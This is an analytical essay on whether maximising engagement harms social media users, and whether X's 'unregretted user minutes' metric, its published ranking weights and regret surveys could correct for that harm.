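Even a perfect measurement of how quitting an app affects people wouldn't show whether raising their engagement harms them. Suppose Ann and Bob each use an app for 40 minutes a day. Ann's first 20 minutes bring her 10 units of benefit, and her next 20 do her 12 units of harm. Bob's first 20 minutes do him 12 units of harm, perhaps because he has to wade through the news, and his next 20 bring him 10 units of benefit. Quitting would leave each of them 2 units better off, but going from 20 minutes to 40 harms Ann and helps Bob.

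| Minutes a day | Ann's total benefit | Bob's total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | −12 |
| 40 | −2 | −2 |

Both would gain 2 units by quitting, but if they cut back to 20 minutes, Ann would gain 12 and Bob would lose 10. A platform deciding whether to add another minute needs to distinguish Ann from Bob, and an experiment in which everyone quits can't do that. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between how much heavy and light users gained by leaving, so their results don't suggest that the harm is concentrated at high levels of use.

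The switch to X's algorithm is a better test because it moderately raised engagement among people who kept using the platform. The test found no significant harm, but it was not precise enough to rule out a small one. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range from 0.10 standard deviations worse to 0.04 better. That range includes a loss as large as the gain from leaving Facebook.

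The evidence doesn't establish that raising engagement above its present level harms users in general. It better supports a narrower worry about politics. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured angry and hostile tweets, and Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing more hostile posts made people on the same platform angrier and less warm towards their opponents. It is reasonable to connect the two findings, but doing so is an inference, because they come from different years and define hostility differently. Any such harm would also come from which posts the ranking selects, and a platform might be able to change that without giving up much engagement.

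A company could answer the general question by varying how strongly it optimises for engagement, much as Gao and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation with best-of-n. It would randomly assign groups of users to feeds optimised to different degrees and track their wellbeing for a year. If wellbeing stopped rising beyond some degree of optimisation, the company could see whether its present feed was past that point. The experiment would still miss harms that affect every group.

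No experiment can safely test what would happen if a platform maximised engagement without limit, so the claim that users would end up worse off rests on argument. The argument is fairly strong when engagement means time, because every extra minute on a feed has to come from something else. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict, a system that could raise minutes to their limit, and was optimised for nothing else, would eventually take them from sleep, work and friends, and most people would be worse off long before minutes reached that limit.

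People can also leave, which limits how much harm a real platform can do. In the model with two selves, they leave as soon as their benefit would fall below zero, so unlimited optimisation can wipe out that benefit but can't make them worse off than they would be without the platform. That protection is weaker for someone who misjudges the effect or can't easily do without the app. The risk also depends on what the platform offers. A site that carries only 20-minute lectures could probably maximise watch time without doing much damage. A site that can search millions of short clips for the ones that are hardest to stop watching is much more likely to find something people would be better off without.

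## Can unregretted user minutes repair the engagement metric?

In the model with two selves, a user who watches ten items may gain a great deal or nothing, and the platform records the same session either way. One obvious repair is to ask her whether she wishes she had spent some of that time on something else, and to leave those minutes out of the count. The remaining minutes are called unregretted user minutes. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X, has repeatedly named them as the quantity to maximise on the platform.

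### What Musk has said about regret

Musk explained the idea to users in December 2022 by saying that many people had told him they regretted spending two hours on TikTok. At a conference in 2023, while he was trying to win back advertisers, he said Twitter's aim was "total user minutes, unregretted", not more users. Gizmodo's *No Regrets* reports both remarks, as well as a poll in which Musk mentioned the target and asked users how their feed compared with six months earlier. Gizmodo gives the results as 49.5% better, 15.9% the same and 38.2% worse, which add up to 103.6%, so at least one figure is wrong. Even correct figures would be weak evidence about regret, because Musk had asked about making the feed compelling, and anyone who had already left Twitter in regret was unlikely to vote.

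In January 2024, Elon Musk published a chart of total "user seconds", which he called the metric that was "hardest to game". The seven-day average was 360.7 billion, or about 100 million hours. In *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024), a source at X says that counting seconds excludes bots, which count as active users whenever they are logged in. But the total still includes seconds that people regret. Robison adds that no other platform reports the figure, so outsiders had nothing to compare it with.

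A year later, on 4 January 2025, Musk brought up regret again when he posted that X's goal was to maximise unregretted user-seconds. He said that too much negativity on the platform was adding to user time but not to unregretted user time. This claim is specific enough to test, because the same posts would have to affect the two quantities differently, but he gave no figures for either. Social Media Today (2025) pointed out that Musk, the most followed person on X, was posting a good deal of negative material himself.

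Neither Musk nor X appears to have published a definition of regret, a survey question that measures it or an estimate of how much time on X people regret. The 2023 poll is the nearest thing to a measurement.

### What X's ranking code rewards

X has published much more about how it ranks posts. In January 2026, Musk promised to release the code within a week and update it every four weeks, though Lee and McMahon (2026) noted his spotty record on such promises. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, which accompanies the code, describes an AI model that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways. The post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the developers removed every hand-made feature, so the model infers what is relevant from each user's past likes, replies, shares and other interactions.

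When people criticised the code, Musk replied that "the algorithm sucks", according to Social Media Today, and in June he called for a complete overhaul.

A much larger release followed in August. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it included the weights for different signals, though X still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Antipov's Russian-language report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists many of the weights. Some time after 24 November, Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI system, listed later values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Nobody seems to have checked his reading independently.

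| Predicted reaction | Weight in August | Weight after 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 5 | 20 if the two people follow each other |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

These weights multiply probabilities, not counts. X's developers added a note saying so after people took the August figures to mean that one report cancelled 468 likes. On average, a report is less than a thousandth as probable as a like, so reports need a large weight to affect the score at all.

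Suppose that X has to choose between a recipe and an angry political post, and that only three of the August weights matter.

| | Recipe | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Score | 0.057 | 0.100 |

The angry post ranks above the recipe because of the replies. If the chance that the user presses "not interested" on the angry post were just over 0.4% instead of 0.3%, the recipe would rank higher. So the button gives users some power over their feeds, and it is the closest signal in the code to regret. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted with approval that Twitter's 2023 code put a high weight on predicted negative feedback.

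But the button records a reaction to one post. Someone who enjoys each of 60 clips and then finds that an hour has gone has no reason to press it on any of them. The button's influence has not clearly grown, either. Between August and late November, X raised the weight on "not interested" by 29% and the weight on a like by 42%, so one press cancelled 79 likes instead of 86.

In October 2026, Musk announced two new models for X's algorithm, one to predict more accurately how long people view each post and another to find posts they are likely to read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* is more cautious, because X had not said how much weight the models would carry or whether every user had them yet. Musk also claimed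 that user active seconds were growing exponentially, which nobody outside X has verified.

To maximise unregretted minutes, X would need to predict regret as well as viewing time. Without predictions of regret, better predictions of viewing time only help it maximise total minutes. Reading to the end is a slightly better sign of interest than time alone, since a person can leave a post on the screen without reading it. But people also read quarrels to the end and later wish they had skipped them.

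X may still be using regret in some way that the code doesn't show. Somebody has to choose the weights, and X could be surveying a few thousand users and adjusting the weights until those users report less regret. That would be a sensible method, and the frequent changes to "not interested" are consistent with it, though they fit many other explanations equally well.

Independent evidence suggests that X's algorithmic feed does not follow what people say they care about. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They compared each user's answers with the posts in that user's algorithmic feed and in the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that clashed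 with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, and that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. The study didn't measure regret, and someone may be glad to have argued with an opponent. But the result would be surprising if X were already good at finding what people endorse on reflection.

### How a platform could measure regret

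The most direct way to measure regretted time is to ask people, shortly after they finish, how much of it they would rather have spent differently. Asking about the whole session will detect regret over an hour spent on 60 clips, even if each clip was enjoyable, but the platform won't learn which clips to remove. Answers about a single post are easier to use in ranking, but they miss regret about the total time spent.

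Few users will answer surveys often, so the platform would have to train a model on the answers it gets to predict the missing ones. YouTube does something close to this, according to its 2021 account of its recommendation system. It asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

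The platform could then score each post by its expected unregretted minutes. Predicting these directly avoids the large errors that can arise from predicting the minutes and the chance of regret separately and multiplying the two. Suppose half of the viewers leave a video after one minute with no regrets, and the other half stay for three minutes and regret them all. The average is two minutes and the chance of regret is 50%, so multiplying gives one unregretted minute per viewer, when the true figure is half a minute. Multiplying overrates videos whenever the people who stay longest regret it most, as they do with moreish content.

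User controls are a third source of information. A user who presses "show less" or chooses her own topics tells the platform what she wants without a survey. *Why do our algorithms want to talk to us?* (Vicente, 2026) describes a feature for tuning topics on Instagram. One creator who tested it thought it could reduce doomscrolling, while Vicente expected that a finely tuned feed might hold people for longer. They could both be right, because a user who sees more of what she asked for may spend more time on the feed but regret less of each minute.

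### Two feeds ranked three ways

Suppose a platform has measured regret perfectly and has to choose between two feeds. People spend 60 minutes a day on the busy feed and regret 20 of them. They spend 45 minutes on the calm feed and regret 3.

| Feed | Total minutes | Regretted | Unregretted | Unregretted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 60 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Calm | 45 | 3 | 42 | 93% |

The busy feed scores higher on total time, and the calm feed scores higher on both other measures. Musk seems to have had this kind of case in mind in 2025, and here his metric corrects the error that comes from measuring engagement.

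The two corrected measures don't always agree, as two more feeds show.

| Feed | Total minutes | Regretted | Unregretted | Unregretted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Endless | 90 | 45 | 45 | 50% |

A platform that maximised the unregretted share of minutes would choose the brief feed, and could improve its score by discouraging all but the most useful ten minutes of use. Maximising the number of unregretted minutes would instead favour the endless feed, whose users regret half of their time on it. The endless feed gives users three more good minutes than the calm one, but also 42 more regretted minutes, which the metric doesn't count.

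It does so because it counts a regretted minute as zero. People who regret 45 minutes usually think they have lost something, such as sleep, and the model with two selves accordingly subtracts the value of whatever else they could have done. The platform could do the same by charging k minutes for each regretted one:

score = unregretted minutes − k × regretted minutes

The calm feed scores higher than the endless one if 42 − 3k is more than 45 − 45k, which is true for any k above 1/14. So even a small penalty fixes this example. But the metric as Musk has described it doesn't include the penalty, and someone has to decide how large it should be.

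Ravi Iyer, a former data scientist at Facebook, raises a different objection in an essay that Gizmodo quotes. He thinks platforms should look for explicitly positive experiences, which are much harder to produce than content that people merely don't regret. A minute that leaves no impression counts in full under Musk's metric. YouTube's four-star bar is stricter because it excludes three-star videos, which few people would call a waste of time.

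### Noisy and selective answers

The calm feed leads the busy one by only two unregretted minutes. If unregretted time varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the platform needs answers from about 3,500 people on each feed to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and X could easily survey that many.

More answers won't help if people understate their regret. Suppose they admit to a fraction f of the minutes they regret. The busy feed then scores 60 − 20f and the calm feed 45 − 3f, so the busy feed ranks higher if f is below 0.88. The ranking therefore reverses if users hide just an eighth of their regretted minutes on each feed. Penalising regretted minutes, rather than just excluding them, makes the ranking less sensitive to underreporting. With k = 1, it reverses only if people admit to less than 44% of their regretted minutes.

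Users who answer the survey may also differ from those who don't. If 300 of 1,000 users regret their visit and 2% of them answer, compared with 6% of the others, 6 users will report regret and 42 will report none. The platform will conclude that 12.5% of users regret their visits when the true figure is 30%. The survey could instead overstate regret if angry users are more likely to answer. The platform can estimate the size of the bias by paying a random sample of users enough that nearly all of them reply.

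A model that predicts people's answers about regret is a reward model, and the feed would use it to pick the best-scoring posts from thousands of candidates. The experiments with gold scores suggest that true regret could start to rise while predicted regret was still falling. YouTube's held-back answers guard against this only if they come from people using the optimised feed.

### When regret fades

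Suppose users spend 60 minutes a day on a feed in January and regret 20 of them. In December they still spend 60 minutes but regret only 5. Unregretted time has risen from 40 minutes to 55, a bigger gain than any change to the ranking is likely to achieve in a year. The feed may have improved, or its users may have got used to it, come to want what it offers, or decided that a habit they can't break must be worth having.

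Users may also report less regret because they have fewer good alternatives. People regret an evening online when they can think of a better way they could have spent it. A user who has stopped seeing her friends, partly because of the app, no longer gives up much by scrolling. She may truthfully report no regret, and the metric then improves because the rest of her life has become worse.

The platform could separate some of these explanations by showing the January and December feeds to both old and new users.

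| | Minutes regretted on the January feed | Minutes regretted on the December feed |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 20 | 20 |
| Users since January | 5 | 5 |

In this pattern, the users have changed but the feed has not improved. If both groups regretted 20 minutes on the old feed and 5 on the new one, the feed would have improved. Even then, new users may regret time on a feed only because they haven't learnt to use it well, and the comparison can't show which group has better judgement.

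Another check is to ask people, before they start, how long they plan to stay. Someone who planned 20 minutes and stayed for 60 has 40 unplanned minutes, whether or not she regrets them. Some unplanned time will be well spent, so reducing it is a poor target, but if regret fell sharply and unplanned time didn't fall at all, that would be a reason to suspect the regret figures. Plans also drift, since after a year of hour-long sessions she may plan to stay an hour.

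### Content made to feel worthwhile

People who make videos would adapt to a measure of regret as they adapt to clicks. They could make better videos, but it would often be easier to make ones that only feel useful, such as lists of productivity tips that nobody follows, or to tell viewers of a political rant that watching it makes them better informed than most people. A viewer who thinks she has learnt something won't report regret, and a survey that evening can't show whether she has learnt anything.

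The response to X's published weights shows how fast this can happen. By November 2026, Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* was advising people who post on X to write for link copies, worth 20 points, and for long reading, which earns a bonus of 0.385 points when a tap leads to ten seconds or more on a post. X has been trying to counter such tactics. Mick found labels in the code for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, predicted replies to a post with the reply label don't count towards its rank, though Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was in force. The labels work on tactics that a machine can recognise from the text, like asking for replies, but a video that is less useful than it feels is harder to label.

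The platform can also inflate its count of unregretted minutes without improving users' experience. A team with a target for the metric could send its surveys after short sessions, word the question gently or drop the users who complain most. These tactics would be easier to spot if the platform published its question, sampling method and response rate.

### People whose minutes don't count

Users judge only whether they regret their own time, so the metric leaves out the feed's effects on other people. A thousand people may spend ten enjoyable minutes each mocking a stranger. That adds 10,000 unregretted minutes, and the stranger's distress doesn't reduce the total, particularly if he isn't on the platform. Time spent reading a false rumour also counts as unregretted if readers enjoy and believe it.

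Users can also regret none of the time they spend on an app and still all prefer that it didn't exist. Suppose that every student at a university uses an app, and that the time it takes leaves each of them 5 units worse off than if it didn't exist. A student who quits alone misses the invitations and jokes that circulate there and ends up 15 units worse off than in a world without the app. She is right to stay, since losing 5 is better than losing 15. If a survey asks whether she should have spent the evening off the app, she can honestly say no, so her minutes count as unregretted.

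*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found signs of such a trap among American college students. On average, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, if others in their network kept using it. By the usual measure, both apps were valuable to them. But users would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. Some people therefore use a platform that they would prefer not to exist. The study covered students and two apps that depend heavily on what one's friends are doing, so the figures may not apply to X, where many people follow strangers.

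A platform could instead ask, for example, whether users would be glad if nobody had the app. But it couldn't use the answers to rank posts, because no ordering of the feed would let a student quit the app alone without missing invitations.

### What similar metrics have achieved

No platform has published results from optimising for unregretted minutes. The nearest evidence is in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Cunningham wrote it with colleagues from industry and universities after a workshop where they compared what platforms had learnt. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back. They also found that platforms can keep more users by adding other signals, including measures of quality and surveys about individual posts. Few users use the controls they are given, but the choices they make with them agree well with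 the surveys.

A company that moved from the busy feed to the calm one would lose a quarter of its viewing time, and about a quarter of its advertising revenue if it sells ads by the minute. But if people leave the busy feed after 9 months and stay with the calm one for 12, the total viewing time per user is the same, since 60 × 9 and 45 × 12 are both 540. A two-week experiment would record only the loss, because it would end before the difference in how long people stay could show up.

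The evidence of benefit to users is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking can alter how often people say they have had particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. So adding survey answers to the ranking may be good for business even if no one can show that it makes users better off. There may still be a benefit too small to detect, and a small improvement for each of many millions of people could be worth having.

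OpenAI has taken a different approach with ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Judging a product by whether people do what they came to do suits a tool better than a feed, because a person who wants to fix a spreadsheet knows afterwards whether she has fixed it, while many people open X with nothing in particular to do. OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that the product is useful. But returning is a form of engagement, and someone dependent on a chatbot will return every day. OpenAI gave no figures for how often people achieve what they came for, so its statement, like Musk's, describes only an aim.

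According to Mick, X's code contains a rule called "negativity" that X has not switched on. The rule would cut the score of a post from a stranger by 70% if it gets more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or far more clicks on its links than usual. This is a crude proxy for negativity, since a flood warning might also get many reposts and few likes. Still, X could switch the rule on for a random half of its users and ask both halves how much of their time they regret. If Musk was right in 2025, total time would fall in the half with the rule on, but unregretted time would not.
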